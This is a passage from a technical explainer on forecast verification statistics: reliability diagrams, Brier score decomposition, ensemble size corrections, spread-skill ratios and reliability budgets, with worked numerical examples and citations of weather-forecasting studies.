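| One | 0.0012 | 0 | 0.0635 | 0.0873 | 0.1983 |

With one bin, the reliability term reduces to calibration-in-the-large. Merging bins never raises the reliability term, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Wide bins can therefore make forecasts look better calibrated than they are. Suppose a forecaster states 0.5 and 0.7 equally often, and the event follows 70% of the 0.5 forecasts and 50% of the 0.7 forecasts. In a single bin from 0.4 to 0.8, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.6, so the forecasts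 look perfectly calibrated.

Stephenson and colleagues combine the two extra terms with the resolution into a "generalized resolution", equal to resolution − V + C. In the example, it is 0.0303 with four bins, 0.0295 with two and 0.0238 with one, so it changes much less than the ordinary resolution. They tested the idea on 4,928 forecasts, from seven climate models, of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the three-part sum exceeded it by up to 25%.

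The gap between the two versions of resolution measures how much the Brier score worsens when a user sees only the forecast's probability category and loses the detail inside it. For the two bins in the table, it worsens by 0.0068. ECMWF's seasonal system at the time published its temperature probabilities this way, in seven categories of unequal width.

The curve also depends on where a verifier plots each bin along the forecast axis. NOAA's *Probability Verification* page uses ten bins and plots them at their midpoints, 5%, 15% and so on. Suppose the lowest bin holds 900 forecasts of 1% and 100 forecasts of 9%, all calibrated. The event will follow about 1.8% of them, so a point plotted at 5% falls well below the diagonal. Plotting the bin at its average forecast, 1.8%, removes this error.

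The choice of bin edges can change the reliability curve. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots 92 days of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three curves look very different. Bins that hold equal numbers of forecasts don't solve the problem, because many forecasts often share the same value at a bin edge.

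### Too few days

Even with sensible bins, chance moves points off the diagonal. If a forecaster correctly states 0.8 on ten days, the event has only a 30% chance of happening on exactly eight of them. The reliability term squares the gaps between forecast probability and observed frequency, so positive and negative gaps can't cancel. For a group of n calibrated forecasts of p, the expected squared gap is p(1 − p)/n. The group has weight n/N in the reliability term, where N is the total number of forecasts, so it adds p(1 − p)/N on average, whatever its size. The total bias therefore grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the record gets longer.

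For example, suppose a calibrated forecaster states each of the ten probabilities 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 on ten days. The expected reliability over the 100 days is 0.0168, more than twice the 0.0077 of the forecaster whose probabilities were wrong. Over 1,000 days it would be 0.0017.

The same scatter pushes observed frequencies away from the base rate, which inflates the resolution. For an event with a base rate of 0.5, sorting 100 days at random into ten equal groups would give an expected resolution of 0.0225, although the true resolution is zero. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard decomposition gives biased estimates and offer a corrected version. The biases cancel in the Brier score itself, so they matter only when interpreting its separate components. Random error remains after the correction, and Siegert's *Variance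 estimation for Brier Score decomposition* derives approximate formulas for the sampling variance of each component.

More bins reduce the distortion from merging different forecasts but increase the noise. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, if the bins hold equal numbers of forecasts, the squared error from noise grows in proportion to the number of bins, while the squared error from merging falls in inverse proportion to the square of that number. The best number of bins then grows as the cube root of the number of forecasts, so eight times as many forecasts justify only about twice as many bins.

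To judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams*, add "consistency bars" to the diagram. The bars show where the points would probably fall if the forecasts were calibrated. Verifiers compute them by resampling:

1. Draw a new set of forecasts at random from those in the record, with repeats allowed, until it is as large as the original.
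2. Give each forecast an artificial outcome. A forecast of 0.8 gets the outcome 1 with probability 0.8 and the outcome 0 otherwise, so the artificial record is calibrated by construction.
3. Sort the artificial record into the same bins and calculate the observed frequency in each.
4. Repeat many times, and for each bin draw a bar over the range that holds, say, the middle 90% of the frequencies.

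R Documentation's *ReliabilityDiagram* describes a function for the statistical language R that uses 10 bins, 500 repeats and a 95% range by default.

For the 1,000 forecasts, a binomial calculation with fixed group sizes gives nearly the same answer as resampling.

| Forecast | Days | Events expected in 90% of calibrated records | Events observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 39 to 61 | 60 |
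| 0.3 | 200 | 49 to 71 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 65 to 85 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 112 to 128 | 90 |

The 0.1 forecasts could be calibrated, because chance could explain their ten extra events. The 0.8 forecasts are clearly too high, and the 0.5 forecasts probably are. Bröcker and Smith also redraw the diagram on probability paper, which stretches the vertical scale so that points at the same height are equally surprising in every bin.

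Each bar applies to only one bin. With ten independent bins and 90% bars, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 65% chance of at least one point falling outside its bar, so one such point is weak evidence of miscalibration.

The bars also assume that the days are independent, but weather comes in spells. Suppose the 150 days with a forecast of 0.8 consist of 30 five-day spells, each wholly warm or wholly cool. The effective number of cases is then 30, and the 90% range widens from 0.75–0.85 to 0.68–0.92. For the 0.5 forecasts, the range widens to 0.35–0.65, which includes the observed 0.40. Only the observed frequency for the 0.8 forecasts would still fall outside its range.

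Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, demonstrate the effect with simulated series of 400 successive forecasts. The forecasts were reliable by construction, yet their curves sometimes strayed far from the diagonal, and they strayed further when neighbouring times were more strongly correlated. As a remedy, Pinson and colleagues resample whole series that preserve this correlation. Their simulations concern forecasts of a full distribution, where every case contributes to every point on the curve. They accept that independence may be a reasonable assumption for forecasts of a single event, because the days with a given forecast probability may be scattered through the record. The assumption is less reasonable when the cases are neighbouring grid points on the same day.

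### Fitting a curve without choosing bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues replace bins chosen by the verifier with a curve fitted to the data. They assume only that the event should not become less frequent as the forecast probability rises, and they fit the non-decreasing curve with the lowest Brier score. This is called isotonic regression, and the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm does it by merging neighbouring forecasts wherever the observed frequency falls. They call the approach CORP, for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based.

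Six forecasts are enough to show the steps.

| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first merge | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the second merge | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

We first sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and write the outcomes underneath. The outcome drops from 1 at 0.2 to 0 at 0.4, so we merge these two cases and give both their average, 1/2. The next outcome, 0 at 0.5, is lower than 1/2, so we merge all three cases and give them their average, 1/3. The sequence no longer decreases, so the algorithm stops. On the diagram, the curve is flat at 1/3 from 0.2 to 0.5. This flat stretch is a bin whose edges were set by the algorithm rather than the verifier.

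The fitted values also give the parts of the Brier score, by the same subtraction that Siegert used. The Brier score is 0.193 for the six forecasts, 0.111 for the fitted values and 0.25 for a constant forecast of the base rate, 0.5. Miscalibration is 0.193 − 0.111 = 0.082, and discrimination, the counterpart of resolution, is 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus the base-rate score equals the Brier score exactly, and none of the three parts is ever negative. If the forecasts take a few distinct values and the observed frequencies never decrease as the forecast probability rises, as in the table of 1,000 forecasts, miscalibration and discrimination equal Murphy's reliability and resolution.

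For Niamey, the fitted curve showed large miscalibration in ECMWF's 52-member ensemble. When 9 to 20 members forecast rain, it rained on 12.5% of days, and when 21 to 42 members did, it rained on 48.1%. The ensemble's miscalibration was 0.066 and its discrimination 0.044, so its Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. A purely statistical forecast scored 0.206. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) later applied the same curves to solar-flare forecasts, and found that those from Belgium's Royal Observatory and Trinity College Dublin overstated the chance of a flare.

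The method removes the arbitrary choice of bins, and in simulations it estimated the true curve more accurately than binning did, except where the true curve was almost flat. Chance still affects the result. In the example, the fitted curve turns forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 into certainty based on one case each. Measured miscalibration is almost always above zero in a finite record, even for a calibrated forecaster, so the curve still needs bands to show the scatter. With the software described in R-universe's *Reliability Diagrams Using Isotonic Regression*, users can place the bands around the diagonal to test calibration, or around the fitted curve to show its uncertainty. Like the earlier consistency bars, these bands are based on the assumption that the order of the cases doesn't matter, which is false when weather comes in spells.

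Assuming that the curve never goes down usually helps, because most dips come from noise. But the assumption would hide a real reversal, such as the one Weisheimer and Palmer found in forecasts of dry summers in Northern Europe. The fitted curve would be nearly horizontal at the base rate. A reader would conclude that the forecasts were uninformative, when dry summers were actually less frequent at higher forecast probabilities.

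### Too few members

A perfect model with too few ensemble members gives a reliability curve flatter than the diagonal, however long the record. Suppose the true probability of an event varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each of ten members independently forecasts the event with that probability, so the observed outcome behaves like an eleventh member. The forecast probability is k/10, where k is the number of members that forecast the event.

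Suppose the day's true probability p is a random point on a line from 0 to 1. Each of the ten members is also assigned a random point on the line and forecasts the event if its point lies below p. These 11 points divide the line into 12 gaps. If k members forecast the event, k + 1 of the gaps lie below p. The outcome is assigned a point in the same way, and this point is equally likely to fall in any of the 12 gaps, so the event happens with frequency (k + 1)/12.

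| Members forecasting the event | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Observed frequency | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.917 |

When all ten members forecast the event, it does not happen one time in 12. The reliability curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.83, which looks like the curve of an underdispersive ensemble, but this ensemble's only fault is its small size. When k members forecast the event, the forecast probability exceeds the observed frequency by (k − 5)/60. Every k from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so the reliability term is 10/3600 = 0.0028. With 50 members, the term would fall to 0.0001, and the event would happen 98.1% of the time when all members forecast it.

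The amount of flattening depends on how predictable the event is. If its true probability were 0.3 every day, the number of members forecasting it would vary by chance, but the event would occur 30% of the time whatever the count, so the curve would be horizontal. At the other extreme, if the true probability were almost always close to 0 or 1, the members would almost always agree and be right. So no fixed correction suits every ten-member ensemble.

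The reliability term measures only a small part of the lost skill. Forecasting the true probabilities would give a Brier score of 0.1667 in this example, and the ten-member ensemble scores 0.1833. Of the 0.0167 difference, only 0.0028 is miscalibration, which a verifier could remove by relabelling k/10 as (k + 1)/12. The other 0.0139 is lost resolution, because the same count can occur on days with quite different true probabilities.

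Tippett, Barnston and Robertson (2006), in *Estimation of seasonal precipitation tercile-based categorical probabilities from ensembles*, report what Richardson found about this in 2001. A small ensemble lowers the Brier skill score, and the damage is greatest in regions where skill is already low. The reason is that a probability counted from M members has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/M. For perfect members, this multiplies the Brier score of the true probabilities by 1 + 1/M. If the true probabilities have a skill score S, the ensemble therefore has

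S − (1 − S)/M

With ten members, a skill score of 0.8 falls only to 0.78, but a score of 0.05 falls to −0.045, so a perfect ensemble appears worse than climatology. With 50 members, 0.05 falls to 0.031. Richardson also found that modest changes in the skill score could mean large changes in the economic value of the forecasts, especially for extreme events.

Tippett and colleagues estimated probabilities by fitting a normal distribution to the ensemble members instead of counting them. For seasonal forecasts of whether a quantity will fall in the lowest third of its climatology, a fit to 24 members can be as accurate as a count of 40 if the true distribution is normal and the season is unpredictable. In a test with a skewed distribution, the fit was better only for small ensembles. Fitting reduces sampling noise, but a wrong assumption about the distribution's shape adds error, which becomes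 the larger of the two once there are enough members.

### Pooling different climates

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, simulate a case like the valley and the plateau, using two small islands with unpredictable weather. The best possible forecast is each island's climatology. Daily temperatures vary around an average of +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the event is a temperature above 0. Each day's 100 ensemble members are random draws from the island's own climatology, independent of that day's weather. The skill should be zero, but the pooled Brier skill score rises as the difference between the islands' average temperatures grows.

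The table gives the result for very large ensembles.

| α | Forecast on the warm island | Forecast on the cold island | Pooled Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

With α = 1, the forecasts have no skill relative to each island's own base rate, but the attributes diagram makes them look excellent. Its two points, at 0.16 and 0.84, lie exactly on the diagonal and far from the no-resolution line. That line is drawn at the pooled base rate of 0.5, which is the wrong benchmark for either island.

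The pooled score also gives some places more weight than others. In another simulation, Hamill and Juras gave one island useless forecasts and the other very good forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed 2. They measured skill with the equitable threat score, which is 0 for random yes-or-no forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. When the event was about equally rare on both islands, the useless forecasts scored about 0, the good ones 0.42, and the pooled score was 0.19, close to the average. When the event became common on the island with good forecasts, their score was 0.53 and the pooled score was 0.50, even though half the days still came from the island with useless forecasts.

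The same effect occurs in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of US forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day. Pooling the whole country gave an equitable threat score of about 0.415, although most individual locations scored much lower. Scoring six climate zones separately and then averaging gave about 0.28.

If separate zones would hold too few cases, verifiers can define the event relative to the local climate, such as a day warmer than the location's median, so that the base rate is the same everywhere. That may not answer the original question, since a farmer worried about frost needs to know whether the temperature will fall below 0 °C, not how it compares with the local median. Hamill and Juras advise verifiers using either method to score the climatological forecasts first and confirm that their skill is zero.

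## Why average spread should equal average error

An attributes diagram tests an ensemble's probabilities for one event at a time. To test the spread, verifiers compare it with the error of the ensemble mean. In a calibrated ensemble the two should be nearly equal on average, with a small difference that depends on the number of members.

### Deriving the equality

The equality follows from exchangeability, which means that the truth behaves like one more member, so swapping it with any member leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For averages and variances, *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* reduces this to three conditions. The truth and the members must have the same long-run mean and the same long-run variance, and the covariance between a member and the truth must equal the covariance between two members.

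The simplest case is a single day on which the truth y and the M members are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and variance V. The ensemble mean m differs a little from μ because it averages only M draws. The error therefore combines two deviations:

y − m = (y − μ) − (m − μ)

The truth's deviation from μ has variance V. The ensemble mean's deviation has variance V/M, because averaging M independent draws divides their variance by M. The two deviations are independent, so their product averages to zero and the variances add up:

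mean squared error = V + V/M = (1 + 1/M)V

With ten members and V = 1, the ensemble mean has a mean squared error of 1.1 and a root-mean-square error of 1.049. The root-mean-square error is 1.225 with two members and 1.010 with fifty. The ten-member temperature forecast had a spread of 3.0 °C, so over many such days its mean should have a root-mean-square error of 3.15 °C. A single member should have a root-mean-square error of 4.24 °C, or √2 times the spread, because it typically deviates from the mean of the forecast distribution as much as the truth does.

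Real members and the real truth are not independent over a whole season, because they all rise in warm spells and fall in cold ones. Fortin, Abaza and colleagues showed in 2014, in *Why Should Ensemble Spread Match the RMSE of the Ensemble Mean?*, that exchangeability is enough. A short proof uses only squared differences between pairs. Let D be the average squared difference between two members. Under exchangeability, the truth also differs from each member by D on average. Two pieces of algebra complete the argument:

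- The variance of the members, with M − 1 as the divisor, is half the average squared difference between pairs, so it averages D/2.
- The squared error of the ensemble mean is the average squared distance from the truth to the members, minus the members' own variance with M as the divisor. It averages D − (1 − 1/M)D/2, which is (1 + 1/M)D/2.

With V = D/2, this is the same result. The proof doesn't need a normal distribution, and V can change from day to day.

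### Averaging over calm and unsettled days

Suppose a large, calibrated ensemble has a spread of 1 °C on half the days and 3 °C on the other half. Its squared error averages 1 on the low-spread days and 9 on the high-spread days, or 5 overall, and the square root of 5 is 2.24 °C. The average of the two spreads is only 2 °C. Comparing 2 with 2.24 would wrongly suggest that this calibrated ensemble has 11% too little spread.

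Fortin and colleagues therefore average the variances first and then take the root, so spreads go through the same steps as errors. This gives 2.24 °C for the spread as well. A formula in a 2021 paper by Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues on the link between error and the CRPS implies that the correct average is √(1 + h) times the plain average, where h is the variance of the daily spreads divided by the square of their mean. Here h is 1/4. If the spread were the same every day, h would be zero and the two averages would agree. The plain average is therefore most misleading when the spread changes a lot with the weather, and that variation is what makes the spread useful.

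### Two corrections for ensemble size

The spread-skill ratio condenses the comparison into one number, with 1 as the target. Let S be the spread (the root of the average variance, with M − 1 as the divisor) and E the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. Without a correction, a perfect ten-member ensemble would have S/E = 0.953. Two corrections are in use:

- Scaled ratio: √((M + 1)/M) × S/E
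- Subtracted ratio: S / √(E² − S²/M)

*GenCast* (2023), on Google DeepMind's neural-network weather ensemble, uses the scaled ratio from Fortin and colleagues. So do *FourCastNet 3* (2025), on another neural weather model, and *Lost in Latent Space* (2025), on neural simulators of physical systems. In *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, Roberts and Leutbecher (2025) write the factor as √((M + 1)/(M − 1)), which gives the same result because they compute the variance with M as the divisor. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), on a model that combines a physics solver with neural networks, uses the subtracted ratio.

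If E² equals (1 + 1/M)S², both ratios are 1; otherwise they differ. The squared error of any ensemble whose members are exchangeable with one another includes S²/M of sampling noise, whether or not its spread is right. The subtracted ratio removes this noise, so it estimates the ratio that the same system would have with unlimited members. The scaled ratio removes the noise that a perfect ensemble would have, which is too much for an underdispersive ensemble and makes its ratio too close to 1.

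The table shows this for a perfect system and for one with a spread of 0.8 whose error would be 1 if the ensemble had unlimited members.

| Definition of the ratio | Perfect, 10 members | Perfect, 50 members | Underdispersive, 10 members | Underdispersive, 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted | 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Scaled | 1 | 1 | 0.813 | 0.803 |
| No correction, divisor M − 1 | 0.953 | 0.990 | 0.776 | 0.795 |
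| No correction, divisor M | 0.905 | 0.980 | 0.736 | 0.787 |

The last row is the definition in *Defining error accumulation in ML atmospheric simulators* (2024). With ten members, the same underdispersive system could have a published ratio anywhere from 0.74 to 0.81, depending on the definition. *Probabilistic Emulation of a Global Climate Model with Spherical DYffusion* (2024) notes that some papers omit the ensemble-size factor, and that this factor matters most for small ensembles.

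The two corrected ratios differ little for large ensembles. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 25 to 56 members, and at those sizes the two ratios for the underdispersive system would differ by less than 0.01. With two members, the scaled ratio would be 0.85 and the subtracted ratio 0.80. The gap also grows as the ratios move away from 1. For ten members, a scaled ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a subtracted ratio of 1.60.

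Some authors invert the ratio. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (Gallant and Wilson, 2026), a study of neural-network forecasts of river flow, removes the average error (the bias) and then divides the remaining error by the scaled spread, so a value of 2 means that the error is twice what the spread implies. To compare published ratios, a reader needs to know the number of ensemble members, the divisor, the correction, and whether the bias was removed.

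### Two curves against lead time

Verifiers usually plot spread and error as two curves against lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). *Spread vs. Skill Plots*, from the documentation for the verification program METviewer, gives an example for air temperature two metres above the ground, with lead times up to 36 hours.

In a calibrated ensemble, the spread and error curves match once the spread includes the correction for ensemble size. Both rise as small initial differences grow, then level off once the forecast has lost all predictability. By then each member is a random draw from climatology, so the spread is the climatological standard deviation. A spread curve below the error curve suggests underdispersion, and one above it suggests overdispersion. The height of the curves also matters, because two systems can both have matching curves while one makes much smaller errors.

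Rodwell (2016), in *Using ensemble data assimilation to diagnose flow-dependent forecast reliability*, plots the curves for ECMWF's forecasts of the 500-hPa height over the Northern Hemisphere in 1996, 2005 and 2014. Over those years the error fell at every lead time and the spread came to match it better. The 2014 curves start much flatter and then grow roughly exponentially over the first five or six days, which is a more realistic pattern of error growth. Rodwell credits many small changes, including better observations and random perturbations of the model physics.

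Spread and error should match only on average. Rodwell also plots daily spread and error for six-day forecasts for Europe in autumn 2015, from the European, British, Japanese, Canadian and US centres. Spread and error do not match closely from day to day, and they could not, because each day's error comes from a single outcome. But the five centres' spreads rose and fell together, which suggests that some days were harder to predict. The averaged curves can't show whether errors were larger on those days; that requires grouping the cases by spread.

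### Bias looks like too little spread

The equality assumes that the truth and the members have the same mean. If the ensemble mean is too warm or too cold by a constant amount, that bias adds its square to the mean squared error but does not change the spread.

Suppose the ten-member temperature ensemble has the correct spread of 3 °C but is always 2 °C too warm. Its mean squared error is 9.9 + 4 = 13.9, so its root-mean-square error is 3.73 °C instead of 3.15 °C. The scaled ratio falls to 0.84, and the ensemble looks underdispersive. A developer could bring the ratio back to 1 by widening the spread to 3.6 °C, but the forecasts would still be 2 °C too warm and their spread would now be too large. Rodwell warns that neglecting bias can lead to this kind of inflation.

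*Lost in Latent Space* therefore interprets a spread-skill ratio below 1 as a sign of either bias or underdispersion. *GenCast* interprets it as underdispersion, but only by assuming that the bias is small. According to *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, bias is rarely negligible in real systems.

To remove the effect of bias, verifiers estimate the bias as the average error and subtract its square from the mean squared error. They have to do this separately at each location. If forecasts are on average 2 °C too warm in a valley and 2 °C too cold on a plateau, the pooled average error is zero, although bias adds 4 °C² to the mean squared error at each.

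Subtracting an average error removes only the part of the error that stays constant. Gallant and Wilson split each network's error into a part that all the networks share and a part that comes from its own random starting weights. The shared part cancels whenever two networks are compared, so it adds nothing to the spread, however large it is. If the shared part changes from day to day, a bias correction doesn't remove it. In that case, a ratio below 1 correctly shows that the spread leaves out part of the uncertainty.

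### Errors in the observations

The derivation compares the ensemble with the truth, but verifiers have only observations, which contain errors of their own. Suppose the ensemble mean misses the truth by 0.8 °C and the thermometer misses it by 0.6 °C, both as root-mean-square values. If the two errors are independent, their squares add up:

0.8² + 0.6² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.0

If thermometer error raises the measured forecast error from 0.8 °C to 1.0 °C, a large ensemble with a perfect spread of 0.8 °C would have a spread-skill ratio of 0.8 instead of 1.

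Verifiers can correct for observation error by subtracting its variance from the mean squared error before comparing the result with the spread. This works if the observations are unbiased, if their errors are independent of both the forecasts and the truth, and if their error variance is known. For short forecasts, the result is sensitive to the assumed variance. If the verifier assumed an observation error of 0.7 °C instead of 0.6 °C, the corrected forecast error would be 0.71 °C, and the perfect ensemble would look overdispersive, with a spread-to-error ratio of 1.12.

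The correction is smaller for longer forecasts, whose errors are larger. With a forecast error of 3 °C, the same thermometer would raise the measured error by only 2%. Weather centres often verify forecasts against an analysis, their best estimate of the state of the atmosphere. Rodwell considers the analysis errors negligible at lead times beyond about two days. At shorter lead times, the forecast and analysis errors may not be independent, because the analysis draws on the centre's own earlier forecast.

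Observation errors can also vary with the weather. River gauges measure water height, which hydrologists convert to flow using a curve that they have to extrapolate for large floods. Typical errors for high flows are 10% to 20%, according to the studies Gallant and Wilson cite, and flow estimates for extreme floods are even more uncertain. Gallant and Wilson therefore put more weight on how their ratio changes with flow than on its absolute size.

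### The reliability budget

Rodwell, Lang and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability in ensemble data assimilation*, combine these corrections in a "reliability budget". A departure is the difference between the ensemble mean and an observation, and the budget splits its average square into four parts:

mean squared departure = bias² + ensemble variance + observation error variance + residual

The ensemble variance includes the size factor 1 + 1/M. The residual is the part that the other three terms do not explain. A positive residual suggests that the ensemble variance is too small, and a negative residual suggests that it is too large.

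Suppose the mean squared departure is 1.40, the bias is 0.4, the ensemble variance is 0.64 and the observation error variance is 0.36. The squared bias is 0.16, so the residual is 1.40 − 0.16 − 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.24. The ensemble variance should have been 0.64 + 0.24 = 0.88, so the spread should have been 0.94 instead of 0.80. The ratio of actual to required spread is therefore 0.85. Dividing the spread by the root mean square departure, without correcting for bias and observation error, would have given 0.68 and exaggerated the shortfall.

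Rodwell and colleagues apply the budget to 12-hour forecasts from the Ensemble of Data Assimilations, the set of parallel analyses that ECMWF uses to estimate the uncertainty of its starting states. At 12 hours, errors have had little time to propagate and interact, so a fault in the ensemble spread still occurs near its cause. Observation errors matter a lot at this range, so they need their own term in the budget.

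Rodwell shows the advantage with 54 forecasts that started with a trough over the Rocky Mountains and unstable air to its east. This pattern often leads to large thunderstorm systems and, several days later, poor forecasts for Europe. By day five, the squared error near Western Europe was more than 15% larger than in about 1,000 other forecasts, but the ensemble variance was slightly smaller. The gap between error and variance there was still not statistically significant.

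The 12-hour budget was much clearer. Rodwell used aircraft measurements of the wind about 12 kilometres up and found a residual around the Great Lakes roughly twice as large as the ensemble variance. If the other terms are right, the ensemble had only a third of the variance it needed, or 58% of the spread. Rodwell thinks observation errors probably don't explain this, because aircraft winds are accurate and plentiful there. The random perturbations of the model physics may be too weak in such storms, or the model may release the storms' heat too low in the atmosphere.

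The residual can't show which of these is right, because it includes every error in the other terms, such as a wrong estimate of the observation error. *A Reliability Budget Analysis of CESM‐DART* (2020) applied the budget to a combined ocean and atmosphere analysis and found that the bias in the west–east wind was generally small in well-observed areas, but the residual was often the largest term. A residual of zero doesn't prove that the spread is correct either, because faults in the ensemble can cancel each other.

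### How the choice of normal shifts the ratio

Forecasts for several weeks or months ahead drift towards the model's own climate, so centres usually issue them as anomalies, or departures from normal. They estimate the model's normal from reforecasts, which are runs of the current model for past years, and the observed normal from observations of the same years. Subtracting these normals removes the bias, but Roberts and Leutbecher show that it also shifts the spread-skill ratio, even for a perfect ensemble.

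Estimating the normal from a small number of years can make the average error differ from the average spread. If the normal for each year includes that year, it moves slightly towards that year's values, and the anomalies and their errors come out too small. With K independent years, the mean squared error is multiplied by (K − 1)/K. If verifiers leave that year out, they avoid this problem but compare the year with an uncertain average of the others, and the mean squared error is multiplied by K/(K − 1). The spread doesn't change in either case, because every member is compared with the same normal.

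| Years of reforecasts | Ratio of a perfect ensemble, year included in the normal | Ratio of a perfect ensemble, year left out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

The same perfect ensemble can therefore look overdispersive or underdispersive by about 12% with five years of reforecasts and about 2.5% with twenty. Adding members doesn't reduce this error, which depends on the number of years.

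Roberts and Leutbecher confirmed this with ECMWF reforecasts for 2001–2020. They used nine members as the ensemble and treated the tenth as the truth, which makes the ensemble reliable by construction. Spread matched error in the raw forecasts. The anomalies looked overdispersive when the climatological normal included the year being forecast and underdispersive when it did not.

One solution is to multiply the ratio by √((K − 1)/K) if the normal included the year and by √(K/(K − 1)) if it did not. This requires independent years, but ECMWF's operational normals for forecasts a few weeks ahead also use reforecasts from neighbouring dates, which are not independent. The other is to calculate a separate normal for each member from that member's own reforecasts. The member normals are then as uncertain as the observed normal, so spread and error change by the same factor and the ratio needs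 no correction for the number of years.

Separate normals also change the forecasts, because they change the spread of the anomalies. For the perfect ensemble with five years of reforecasts, they improved the CRPS by less than 0.5%. For the real forecasts, verified against a reanalysis, they improved the forecasts of some variables and worsened others, because the underlying ensemble was not perfectly reliable. Separate normals affect the ratio much more than the score, so the choice of normal matters most when developers use the ratio to tune the spread or to compare systems with different numbers of reforecast years.

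## Plotting error against spread, bin by bin

Average spread can equal average error even if the spread is too small on some days and too large on others. In *Improving Medium-Range Ensemble Weather Forecasts with Hierarchical Ensemble Transformers* (2023), Ben Bouallègue, Weyn and colleagues corrected ECMWF's temperature forecasts with a simple statistical method that shifts and rescales the members, and separately with a neural network. Averaged over the globe, the statistical method matched spread to error better. But when they grouped the forecasts by spread in a spread-skill diagram, the network's spread followed the error more closely.

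### Drawing the diagram

1. For every case, calculate the ensemble's spread and the error of its mean.
2. Sort the cases by spread and divide them into groups, for example ten groups of equal size.
3. For each group, calculate the spread (the root of the average variance) and the root-mean-square error.
4. Plot one point per group, with spread on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis.
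5. Add the diagonal, where error equals spread, and a histogram of the spreads.

Ensemble size matters here as it does for the overall ratio. Over all cases, a perfect ten-member ensemble has an error 5% larger than its spread, which raises its whole curve slightly. *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows* (Rupp, Spaeth and Birner, 2026) removes this offset by multiplying the squared error by M/(M + 1). The formulas of Haynes and colleagues leave it in. These formulas also average standard deviations instead of variances, which makes little difference within a narrow group.

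The cases should share a lead time, or at least a range of lead times over which the average spread is steady. Spread and error both grow with lead time, so a diagram that mixes one-day and ten-day forecasts will slope upwards even if spread is unrelated to error at any one lead time. Rupp and colleagues study forecasts for days 14 to 46 because the average spread has levelled off by then.

The table gives an example with 1,000 temperature forecasts from a large ensemble. For simplicity, all the days in a group have the same spread.

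| Days | Spread (°C) | Error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

Over all 1,000 days, the spread is 2.24 °C and the error is 2.23 °C, so the spread-skill ratio is 1.00. The ensemble would pass the overall test, although its error on the 400 calmest days is 50% larger than its spread.

### Reading the points

A point above the diagonal means that the ensemble is underdispersive at that spread, and a point below means that it is overdispersive. In the example, the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, with a slope of about 0.6. The error increases with the spread, but by a smaller amount, so a forecaster should be less confident than the spread suggests on calm days and more confident on unsettled days.

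A slope greater than 1 means that the spread varies too little, and a slope less than 1 means that it varies too much. Rupp and colleagues simulated both faults with 3,000 artificial forecasts by 100-member ensembles, in which the true standard deviation varied from 0.7 to 1.3. The slope was 1.78 when the ensemble's standard deviation varied only from 0.925 to 1.075, and 0.58 when it varied from 0.475 to 1.525. They plotted squared error against variance, a common alternative to plotting the square roots of both.

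The choice of axes affects what a bias looks like. Suppose an ensemble has correct spreads of 1 and 3 °C but is always 2 °C too warm. Its errors are √(1 + 4) = 2.24 °C and √(9 + 4) = 3.61 °C. On the ordinary axes the curve has a slope of 0.68, as if the spread exaggerated differences in uncertainty. On squared axes the points are (1, 5) and (9, 13), both 4 above the diagonal, and the slope is 1. A constant bias is therefore easier to recognize on squared axes, because it shifts the curve upwards without tilting it.

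The horizontal range of the curve shows how much the spread varies, and the histogram shows how many cases each point represents. The bins with the largest spread often contain few days. If a bin contains n independent cases with normally distributed errors, chance changes its RMS error by roughly 1/√(2n) of its value, or 10% for 50 cases. When Rupp and colleagues simulated perfect 100-member ensembles with only 60 forecasts, one record had a slope of −0.15 and another had a slope of 1.46.

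### SSREL and SSRAT

Haynes and colleagues condense the diagram into two numbers. The spread-skill reliability, SSREL, is the average vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases:

SSREL = Σ (n/N) |error − spread|

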